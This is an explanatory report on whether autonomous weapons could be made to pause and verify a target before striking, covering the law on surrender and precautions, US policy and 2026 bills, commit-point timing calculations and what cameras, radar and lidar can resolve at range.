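# Could autonomous weapons be required to pause and verify before firing? Sensors, deception and communications

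## What a pause-and-verify requirement would demand

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and are now considering using them against a wider range of targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation or a ban.

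A pause-and-verify requirement would be a narrower rule, under which the weapon must hold fire until a specified check shows that the target is lawful. People are the hardest targets to check, because a soldier who surrenders or is disabled by wounds is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them from that moment.

### From activation to strike

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, shows how an autonomous weapon works. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper on the law of targeting. A crew member activates the gun by switching it to automatic. Its radar then searches the area around the ship, and a computer compares the speed and course of each object with stored values for an incoming missile. If an object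 matches, the computer selects it as the target and the gun fires. Nobody on board has to do anything after activation, although someone is normally watching and can stop the gun.

The stored values are the weapon's target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war), lists heat, shape, movement, weight and radar signature among the things a profile can use. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. Even a landmine meets it in a rudimentary way, since its profile is the pressure or presence of a body, and it selects and strikes its target in practically the same event.

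A pause-and-verify requirement adds a step between selecting a target and striking it, and how much that step must achieve depends on the weapon. A system that fires at incoming missiles does not have to check whether its target is surrendering. The step must achieve more for a loitering munition, which circles over an area looking for a target and then dives on it. Its crew may activate it at launch, well before it finds a target, and the facts on the ground can change in the meantime. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, and a similar truck nearby may be full of fleeing civilians.

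Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons in the easier cases. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching in real time. The operator supervises the weapon and can approve, refuse or stop an attack.

Reports from Ukraine suggest that this is changing. *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* (New Scientist, October 2023) reported that drones made by the Ukrainian company Saker had found and attacked targets on their own, on a small scale. The account depended heavily on the manufacturer, and the drones were looking for vehicles, so it is weak evidence about any particular death. In the more common practice, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Locking on to a target that a person has already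 chosen does not in itself make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Someone who sees only the impact cannot tell whether a pilot or the software chose the target, which will make it harder to investigate whether a drone complied with a pause-and-verify requirement.

### The law the check would serve

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

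Because the test includes what an attacker *should* recognise, it is partly objective, and an army arguably cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its sensor was too crude to detect raised hands. According to the ICRC, using weapons against people when those weapons cannot recognise a clear surrender, or an obviously helpless person, may in some circumstances amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The risk is greatest with swarms, which could strike many people who are already out of the fight.

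Two of the duties in Article 57, which covers precautions, bear directly on a pause. The first is that those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. Those prohibitions include Article 41, so confirming that a person is an enemy soldier is not enough. The second is to call off or halt an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has signed the Protocol without ratifying it, but the ICRC regards both duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

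"Feasible" has the settled meaning of "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The duty to verify therefore varies with the circumstances, and a crew with a missile seconds away has to check less than a crew whose drone can circle for another half hour. A pause-and-verify requirement would replace part of this flexible duty with a fixed one, because the check would be required whatever the commander thought of the circumstances. A fixed duty is easier to enforce, but it will sometimes be wrong for the situation.

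On the ICRC's reading of the law, an attacker who chooses a very fast weapon cannot then plead that its speed left no time for precautions. Precautions that another weapon would have allowed still count as feasible, and if a slower weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it.

### When the attack begins

Article 57 does not mention machines, and lawyers disagree about when its duties apply to a weapon that finds its own targets. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessments, and no one intervenes after activation, so humans must make them beforehand. It cites as support the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several duties begin when a soldier lays the mine, before anyone steps on it.

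The person who activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which anyone could be that sure about strikes on people. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and limits where other autonomous weapons may operate and what they may target.

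A self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and presumably an onboard check for surrender would not either. But such features matter when a commander is choosing between weapons, because the law may require the one that an operator can quickly stop.

Sari argues instead that nobody can fully discharge the duty to verify when activating the weapon, because the duty concerns the actual target. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, which means establishing which actual person or object is about to be hit. Individuation cannot happen until the weapon has found something. An operator can verify in advance that tanks of a certain type are lawful targets, but not that a particular object is such a tank. If Sari is right, the duty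 is completed between selection and strike, and a rule about that moment has a firmer basis in existing law than the ICRC's account would give it.

The opposing view is that the law requires no human judgement at each strike. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2023) places the duties on people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations. On this view, a commander has complied if they had good reason, when activating the weapon, to expect its strikes to be lawful. Article 57 gives this view some support, since it applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack and requires them to do what is feasible. The view is less convincing when the target is a person and hours pass between activation and strike, because compliance with Article 41 then depends on a forecast made at activation.

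Despite their public disagreement, the ICRC and the Pentagon both place human judgement at or before the weapon's activation. They differ mainly over how much a commander can foresee at that point. Neither position clearly requires a pause before each strike, so requiring one would take a new rule.

### Three forms of the requirement

"Pause and verify" can mean three quite different things, depending on what releases the shot.

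| Form | What releases the shot | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The weapon's own sensors and software confirm the stated conditions | The weapon fires once the conditions are met |
| Operator approval | An operator looks at the selected target and approves the strike | The weapon holds fire |
| Timed delay | A set period ends without a refusal | The weapon fires |

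A self-check might require two different sensors to agree, or an image of the target that shows no sign of surrender. Its great advantage is that it needs no radio link, but on the ICRC's view it does the least to meet the legal duty.

Requiring operator approval changes what kind of weapon it is. US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The ICRC's reasoning supports a similar distinction. If activation is the point after which the weapon needs no human being, then a weapon that waits for approval is activated only when the operator approves. The operator has to foresee the next few seconds instead of the next few hours, so most of the ICRC's difficulty about changing circumstances shrinks. But the weapon cannot attack where no signal reaches it, and the ability to do so is one of the main reasons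 for building autonomous weapons. A rule that requires approval for every strike is in substance a ban on autonomous attack, and its drafters should expect opponents to treat it as one.

A timed delay leaves the weapon autonomous, because it will fire when the time runs out unless the operator cancels the attack. It will therefore strike if the operator is distracted or the screen freezes, and also if the communications link breaks, unless the rule stops the clock when the link fails. Supervised guns like the Phalanx already come close to this form, because the operator can cancel an attack, but the operator is not guaranteed any particular amount of time to do so.

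The forms can be combined. A self-check could discard doubtful targets and an operator could approve what is left. Any rule must also specify what the weapon does when the check cannot be completed.

The check could be built into the weapon, or crews could be ordered to carry it out. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. A commander under pressure could lift a check that rests only on orders by issuing a new one. Someone judging whether a weapon meets the requirement would therefore need to know what its hardware and software let it do, as well as the rules for its use.

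### What US policy requires now

The best-known national rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires none of the three forms. Usually called Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

People, including some in the armed forces, often take this to mean that a human must authorise each attack. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones at the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 policy published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he "is simply wrong." The judgement can come earlier, when officers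 decide where to send the weapon, for how long and against what.

The Directive adds a review of certain weapons by senior officials. As far as outsiders can tell, this has been a light burden. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it.

Two decisions in January 2026 bear on the Directive's future, though neither rewrote it. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies supplying AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That month's AI strategy memo also set up Swarm Forge, a programme for trying out new ways of fighting with AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. The January 9 order concerned the limits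 that suppliers had set in their contracts, and it soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Without supplier limits, more depends on what counts as lawful, so the argument over Article 57 has practical consequences.

On June 5 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would contain the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security, and was due by early September. Anyone drafting a requirement based on the Directive should therefore check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

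### What Congress and the Geneva talks have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) is the bill closest to a pause-and-verify requirement. Representative Don Beyer introduced it on July 16 with three co-sponsors, one of them a Republican.

Under the first, the Pentagon would have to provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces decide to use an autonomous weapon intending to kill. Because of the "or", any one of the three would be enough. Approval is the second form of the requirement, but a timed delay could count as oversight, and so could an officer who watches a screen with no guaranteed time to react.

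The second provision is stricter and would last five years. A commander or operator would have to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* summarised this as a check against a non-AI source. That is the natural purpose, but the wording could be read to accept a second source that is itself an AI system. The bill also doesn't specify when the verification must happen. If "any target" means the actual vehicle or person, the operator can only verify it after the weapon has found it, so the provision amounts to operator approval. If it means the category of target, the operator can verify it before launch and the weapon never has to pause. This is the same question about individuation that Sari raises, and a few more words in the bill would settle it.

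The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces, so the Phalanx could operate as it does now. It does not mention surrender or wounds. It would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. This would be useful because both sides of the debate now mostly guess at the size of that drawback.

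The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697), or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, mainly regulates how weapons are designed. A covered weapon would have to complete its attack within a set time, area and set of targets, or break off until an operator and a commander had reassessed. A designated commander would also have to review any use of force against targets not previously authorised, and any action likely to cause an unintended engagement. These pauses would begin when the weapon reached the limits of its instructions. A soldier who surrendered inside the approved area and matched the approved target profile would not obviously trigger one.

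The HALO Act is firmer about lost communications. If an unmanned weapon's link failed or degraded, the weapon could not select and attack individual targets, groups or classes of target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This is ambiguous when the operator has approved a class, such as one model of tank, but no particular tank before the link drops. Read strictly, the clause requires the weapon to hold fire, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. Elsewhere the bill distinguishes a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, from a type of tank, which suggests that its drafters saw the difference.

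The HALO Act also allows, but does not require, tests to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject what the system recommends. These seem to be the most important things to test if the requirement takes the form of approval or a timed delay.

Other proposals would write the Directive's own standard into law. The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill would bar the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add a similar limit on offensive lethal force to the defence bill, but the secretary of defence could waive it. The Directive has never required a person to approve each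 strike, so putting its phrase in a statute would make the standard harder to repeal but would not add a pause.

International rules are further off. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

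The definition of an autonomous weapon that negotiators agree on will help determine which weapons the new rules cover. A draft that the chair of the Geneva expert group circulated in June, which Sari quotes, covers weapons able to identify, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". That includes a weapon on a timed delay, because it fires if nobody intervenes, but excludes one that cannot fire without an operator's approval. A state could therefore escape the rules by adding an approval button, however little time or information the operator had.

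## How long a weapon can wait before it must fire or break off

A check can prevent a wrong strike (an attack on a protected person or object) only if there is time to make it and act on the result. That time starts when the weapon or its operator can see the target well enough to identify it. It ends at the commit point, the last moment at which it is still possible to call off the attack. For a weapon flying towards its target, the calculation is simple:

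*time available = (distance at identification − distance at commit point) ÷ closing speed*

The closing speed is how fast the gap between the weapon and the target shrinks, so it includes any movement by the target. For example, a small attack drone might fly at 30 metres per second, identify a person at 150 m and commit at 30 m. It would cover the 120 m between those points in 4 seconds.

### Finding the two distances

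The 30 m is an assumption, but research on collision avoidance suggests that it is about right. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, built a small civilian drone that dodges thrown balls. They give a formula for the distance inside which dodging is no longer certain to work:

*critical distance = clearance + closing speed × (reaction delay + manoeuvre time)*

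The manoeuvre time is √(2 × sideways distance ÷ acceleration). In tests, a drone took about 75 milliseconds from first detecting a ball to commanding a dodge, and about a third of a second to move aside.

The same geometry applies to an attack drone that has to miss a person. If it must pass 3 m to one side and can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 0.77 seconds. With the same reaction delay, the commit point is 28 m from the person.

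That is close to a best case. A drone carrying a heavy warhead turns more slowly, and recognising a surrender will probably take longer than detecting a ball. Each extra second of delay, whether in the software, the datalink or the operator's decision, moves the commit point 30 m farther from the target. Mandaokar and Rinner also allowed a margin by having their drone start its dodge 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision. The same margin here would put the commit point at 48 m and leave 3.4 seconds.

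They found that processing time mattered much less than detection range and agility, so a faster chip would hardly lengthen the pause. Flying slower would lengthen it more. At 10 metres per second, the same drone could wait until it was about 12 metres from the target before committing, which would allow a pause of 14 seconds instead of 4.

The identification distance is much less certain. The operator of the Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian attack drone, can designate a target from up to 1,000 m away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026). The drone then finishes the attack by itself. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the same guidance module steers drones over the last 400 to 500 m, against people as well as equipment. At 30 m/s, 1,000 m would give 32 seconds against a stationary target. That would fall to under 20 seconds if the target were a vehicle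 driving towards the drone at 80 km/h, and rise to about two minutes if it were driving away at that speed.

But these are distances at which the software can keep tracking a target that a person has already selected. Seeing whether someone has raised their hands takes far more detail, so the weapon has to be closer. Using the lock-on distance in the formula would therefore overestimate the time available for a check.

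The table applies the calculation to several weapons. The 400 m and 1,000 m distances come from the reports above. The other figures are illustrative, and anyone assessing a real weapon should replace them with measurements.

| Weapon and target | Distance at identification | Distance at deadline | Closing speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone, person | 150 m | 30 m | 30 m/s | 4 s |
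| Small attack drone, locked on at 400 m | 400 m | 30 m | 30 m/s | 12 s |
| Small attack drone, locked on at 1,000 m | 1,000 m | 30 m | 30 m/s | 32 s |
| Loitering munition in its final dive | 500 m | 75 m | 60 m/s | 7 s |
| Ship's gun, incoming missile | 10 km | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 28 s |
| Fixed sentry gun, person walking towards it | 500 m | 50 m | 1.5 m/s | 5 min |
| Homing torpedo, ship that its sonar has found | 1,500 m | 100 m | 25 m/s | 56 s |

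Nobody can call back a shell, so the two guns are committed once they fire. Each can wait only until the last moment when firing would still be useful, and the threat determines when that is. Once the missile is 1.5 km from the ship, the ship's gun has at most 5 seconds before it arrives. The sentry gun seems to have plenty of time only if the approaching person has to come close to do any harm. Someone with a rifle may be able to hit the gun's own side from 500 m.

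### Hovering, circling and breaking off

A weapon that can stop has much more time than the formula suggests. Braking at 10 m/s², the small drone needs 45 m to stop from 30 m/s. If it starts braking in time, it can hover short of the person and keep looking until its battery runs low. However, *Performance analysis and design of loitering munitions* (Voskuijl, 2021) lists low endurance and a limited top speed as the main disadvantages of rotorcraft, which armed forces use mostly for fighting in towns.

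Most loitering munitions have fixed wings and cannot stop, so for them a pause means another circle. The time this takes depends on the speed and the angle of bank:

*time for one circle = 2π × speed ÷ (g × tan of the bank angle)*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A munition flying at 40 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees takes about 26 seconds to fly a full circle, which is about 330 m across. At a gentler bank of 30 degrees, a full circle takes 44 seconds. A swivelling camera may be able to watch the target throughout, but a fixed camera in the nose will lose it for most of the circle.

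Some manufacturers already expect crews to pause before attacking. The American company AeroVironment advertised that its Switchblade 600 could fly up to 80 km and then make "multiple confirmatory orbits" before attacking, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). An operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort, then attack the same target or another one later.

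This freedom shrinks quickly once the munition dives. The table assumes a 45-degree dive at 60 metres per second and a pull-out at three times the force of gravity. Levelling out then takes about 55 m of height, so the munition must start to pull out at least 75 m or so from the target if it is to resume circling. It could still swerve into empty ground a little later, but that would destroy it. A pause-and-verify requirement should specify which of these counts as breaking off, because operators may hesitate to abort if doing so always destroys the weapon.

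Several munitions have some kind of abort function. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) describe 24 munitions from public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and warn that their entries are indicative rather than definitive. After an abort, the Israeli Hero-120 can automatically go back to circling, attack again or fly to a recovery area. The makers of Fire Shadow, which Britain later cancelled, promised that an operator could divert it "at the last moment" if non-combatants appeared. Israel Aerospace Industries offers similar control over the Mini Harpy. Judging one of these weapons would require knowing how close to the target it can still abort, measured at attack speed with a warhead on board, and "the last moment" doesn't specify that distance.

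The Harpy is a munition that homes in on radar signals. If the radar shuts down during the attack, the Harpy breaks off without any command and returns to circling. So at least one existing weapon can call off its own attack when the target changes. This is a very easy case, because the signal the munition is following disappears. A radar that has stopped transmitting is usually still a lawful target, and the obvious purpose of the function is to avoid wasting the munition. A soldier who surrenders still gives off heat and has the shape of a person, so a weapon that homes in on heat or shape would have no comparable change to react to.

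Guided missiles and bombs generally can't hover or circle, so the most a crew can do is steer them away while it still has control. Many are "fire-and-forget" weapons, which home in on a chosen target by themselves after launch. If they have no link for receiving new commands and no automatic abort, their commit point is the launch.

### What waiting costs

A short pause uses little fuel or battery power. Watts and Bode list endurances of 40 minutes for the Russian Lancet-3, 60 minutes for the Hero-120 and nine hours for the Harpy. A 26-second circle would use about 1 per cent of the Lancet-3's flight time and less than 0.1 per cent of the Harpy's. Limited endurance is a stronger objection to pausing when the munition has used most of its battery reaching the target area, or when a rule requires a new circle after every doubtful result.

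Exposure to fire is more serious. A circling munition passes the same defenders repeatedly, and a hovering drone is an easy target. The harm from waiting depends on what the weapon is protecting. If defenders shoot down an attack drone while it waits, its owner loses a cheap machine. DroneXL put the price of a drone with the same guidance module as the Kolibri at about $448 in September 2025. If a ship's gun waits too long, the crew may die, which is the main argument for exempting defensive systems.

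A weapon that waits can also lose its target. A vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels about 570 m in the 26 seconds a munition takes to fly one circle. Some radars transmit so briefly that even a short check would outlast the signal. An executive at Israel Aerospace Industries said the Mini Harpy was designed for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Losing a lawful target this way is a wrong hold, and the target may go on to kill people.

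Long searches also increase the danger to everyone else. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a 1980s Tomahawk anti-ship missile that could search for its target. The area it had to search depended on how far the target ship could have moved since launch. That area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area, which then contains more vessels that might match the target profile.

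A later American weapon, LOCAAS, was meant to hunt for mobile missile launchers across 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A datalink could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required a weapon to stop or ask an operator for further input if it could not finish in the intended time. This rule limits the length of the whole mission, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has looked at a particular target recently.

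### How a check goes stale

Every check applies to the target as it was when the sensor recorded it. A person can walk 6 m in 4 seconds and drop a rifle in less. The ICRC points out that someone can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. It concludes that armed forces should use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike.

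A check's age at impact is the time from the sensor reading to the decision plus the time from the decision to impact. It cannot be less than the time the weapon takes to reach the target from its commit point, after which it cannot abort. This minimum is about one second for the small drone, and roughly the same or less for a sentry gun's bullet travelling 500 m. For a fire-and-forget missile that cannot abort, it is the whole flight time.

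A weapon that checks a target, waits ten seconds and then fires on the original result uses older information than one that fires at once. A timed delay has this defect unless a sensor or an operator keeps watching the target. It would therefore be better to require the check to continue up to the commit point, or to limit how old it can be at impact, than to require only a pause of a certain length.

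Even a person in control of a weapon may not be able to break off an attack in time. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and at least ten people died. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the pilot saw the train less than a second before impact and could not divert the bomb because "it was locked". Ekkehard Wenz, a German analyst, studied the released video and argued that the crew had considerably more time.

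A committee advising the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, examined both accounts. It concluded that even on Wenz's estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react. It considered the bridge a legitimate target and found too little basis for investigating the first bomb. Whether the crew could have saved the train depends on where the commit point was and when the train became visible, and a weapon that recorded both would remove much of the dispute.

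The second bomb is more troubling because the crew had the kind of pause that a verification requirement would demand. The aircraft circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge, but smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the crew could not see enough to make another check. The train had slid forward, and the bomb hit it again. The committee was divided over whether the second strike was reckless, though it agreed not to recommend an investigation.

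Losing the link can also leave a check out of date by the time the weapon hits. The Kolibri continues its attack after its operator loses contact. If jamming cuts the link just after the operator has chosen a target 1,000 m away, the operator's commit point comes at that moment, more than 30 seconds before impact, even though the drone could physically turn away until the last second or so.

### Whether a check at launch can replace one at impact

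*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), is the fullest treatment of this problem. It distinguishes between autonomous weapons on a "tight leash" and those on a "long leash". It discusses the ethics of these weapons but does not address the law.

A weapon is on a tight leash if it is fast or has a short range, and chooses among a few targets that someone is already observing at launch. Sparrow thinks that such a weapon may not need to recognise surrender, because the person launching it can check for it before launch. He compares the weapon to a torpedo. The American Mk 48 may run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range, and some other heavy torpedoes for about 30. He thinks that destroying an enemy ship that surrendered during the run would be a tragedy but not a war crime.

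A weapon on a long leash travels or loiters for a long time, or has a wide choice of targets. Sparrow's example is an underwater drone ordered to attack all military shipping in a large area. Nobody has checked whether the particular ship it finds has surrendered. The person who launches the drone could be said to accept responsibility for a small, known risk, as with the torpedo. Sparrow takes this argument seriously but raises two objections. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person in danger, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. Second, sending out a weapon to which nobody can surrender may amount to denying quarter. That depends on whether soldiers must preserve the enemy's chance to surrender or only avoid denying it on purpose.

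He adds that if launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might hit, having more possible targets makes it more likely that one has already surrendered. If each target has a 1 per cent chance of having surrendered, the chance that at least one of 50 has done so is about 40 per cent. This argument depends heavily on what counts as an attack. The ICRC also treats an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, but it counts only the people and objects that the weapon actually selects and strikes.

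The law on mines is a mixed precedent. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and an old treaty requires free-floating naval mines to become harmless within an hour. Yet anti-tank mines remain lawful, even though they can't recognise surrender either. Sparrow is "conflicted" about the long leash.

His distinction is useful, but time alone cannot decide which leash a weapon is on. The Mk 48's longest run is as long as the Lancet-3's entire endurance. The torpedo is easier to justify because someone has identified that particular ship, and the ship is unlikely to surrender during the run. Soldiers under attack can surrender or collapse at any moment. Suppose, for illustration, that each soldier in a failing position has the same chance of doing so each second, with an average wait of ten minutes. The chance that a check has gone out of date is then 1 − e^(−*t*/600), where *t* is its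 age in seconds. That is 0.7 per cent after 4 seconds, 5 per cent after 32 seconds and 98 per cent after 40 minutes.

The real rate would not be constant. Sparrow notes that the risk does not keep rising in proportion to time, because captors eventually take surrendered soldiers away. But people are probably most likely to surrender when they see the weapon coming, which is after any check at launch. For attacks on people, then, a check at launch can reasonably replace one at impact only when the flight lasts a few seconds and the operator has been watching those same people. Even then, if the weapon can still turn away and someone is still watching, there is little excuse for not continuing to check during the flight. A loitering munition that finds its own human targets needs a new check each time it finds one, however careful its crew was at launch.

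## What sensors can show at range, at night and through smoke

The calculation that a small attack drone would have 4 seconds to call off its attack assumed that the drone could identify a person at 150 m. Whether that is realistic depends on the sensor, the weather and what the drone has to establish. A warm shape in a field is enough to show that somebody is there, but showing whether that person is holding a rifle takes several times as much detail.

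### How each sensor forms a picture

A daylight camera records reflected light. It shows the finest detail and is the only sensor that shows colour, so it is the best one for showing a uniform or a white cloth. However, it needs light and clear air.

A thermal camera works in complete darkness because it records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Each pixel shows how warm a patch of the scene appears, so a white flag may look the same as a green one. Ordinary window glass blocks most of this radiation, which hides anyone behind a closed window.

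Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed well, even at night and through smoke, but it gives a very coarse picture. An antenna 10 cm wide, using the 4 mm wavelength common in car radars, has a beam about 8 m wide at 200 m, so two people standing side by side may appear as one echo. A walking person's swinging limbs produce a recognisable pattern of speeds, but someone standing still with raised hands or lying wounded produces almost no such pattern.

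Lidar does the same with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional set of points. It needs no daylight, but the points spread out with distance. Pulses 0.1 degrees apart land 35 cm apart at 200 m, so about five rows of one or two points each fall on a standing person.

### Pixels on target

For either kind of camera, the patch of the scene that one pixel covers grows in proportion to distance:

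*width covered by one pixel = distance × pixel size ÷ focal length of the lens*

A thermal camera with 12-micrometre pixels and a 19 mm lens would fit on a small drone. At 200 m, each pixel covers about 0.13 m, so a person 1.75 m tall is about 14 pixels high and four wide, and an arm is less than one pixel wide. The arm's warmth still affects the pixels it crosses, but each of them blends it with the background. At 100 m, the person is 28 pixels high and the arm is between one and two pixels wide. From directly overhead, the camera shows only the head and shoulders, which are about four pixels across at 200 m.

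Daylight cameras usually have more and smaller pixels than thermal cameras. If the thermal detector is 640 pixels wide, the 19 mm lens gives it a view of about 23 degrees. A daylight camera with 4,000 pixels across the same view would cover 2 cm per pixel at 200 m, making the person almost 90 pixels high and the arm about five wide. A weapon that passes a check at noon may therefore fail the same check at midnight from the same distance. A requirement would work better if it specified a minimum number of pixels on the target rather than a type of camera or a distance.

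### Detecting, recognising and identifying

The usual way to decide how many pixels are enough goes back to 1958 and John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army. Johnson had observers look through viewing devices at military targets and at patterns of dark and light bars in the same scene. He then worked out how many pairs of bars an observer could make out across a target at the greatest distance where they could still perform a given task.

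*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports Johnson's finding that detecting something of military interest takes about 1 line pair. Seeing which way it is facing takes 1.4, recognising its class (a tank or a jeep, say) takes 4, and identifying which member of the class it is takes 6.4. Each line pair needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the light. Johnson counted line pairs across the target's narrowest dimension, but later practice typically uses the square root of the target's area, according to Laser Focus World's *Surveillance cameras steal away the night*.

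These figures give only an even chance of success, which is a poor standard for deciding whether to kill someone. Later versions of the model estimate the chance at other levels of detail:

*probability = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r*

Here *r* is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent chance. With twice that number, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The same camera would have to be at half the distance to achieve this.

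Johnson meant his figures as a rough guide and knew they would change with contrast and viewing angle. In one experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, detection required 0.5 line pairs against a plain background and 2.5 against a cluttered one. Movement helps, and modellers traditionally assume that a moving target needs only two-thirds as many line pairs as a still one. A wounded person lying motionless is therefore harder to find than a soldier running forward. Observers also differ greatly. In a 1969 study of letter and number recognition, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent.

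All these figures describe people looking at screens, so they apply fairly directly to a requirement for operator approval, at least when the operator receives the picture at full quality. Software that checks the image by itself may do better or worse, and has to be measured separately.

### A weapon or a tool

From about 2005, the US Army's night-vision laboratory adapted this method to objects that people carry. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects*, photographed 12 one-handed objects, ranging from harmless to potentially lethal, from 12 angles in visible light and two infrared bands. They blurred the pictures in steps to find how much detail observers needed. They then also reduced the number of pixels to imitate greater distances and check the model's predictions. The set included a mobile phone and a hand grenade, according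 to Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery versus 3D*.

A larger test in 2010 came closer to what a weapon would face. For *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues filmed seven actors on a grassy field in Maryland, by day and by night, dressed as nine kinds of people, including soldiers, insurgents, labourers and reporters. The fighters carried rifles at the ready or anti-tank weapons on the shoulder. The civilians held harmless objects, such as a broom, a shovel, a stack of pipes or a television camera, in similar positions. Observers, most of them serving military personnel, had to score at least 95 per cent on a practice test to take part. They then viewed clips or still images with different amounts of blur and chose which of the nine types each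 showed, with no time limit.

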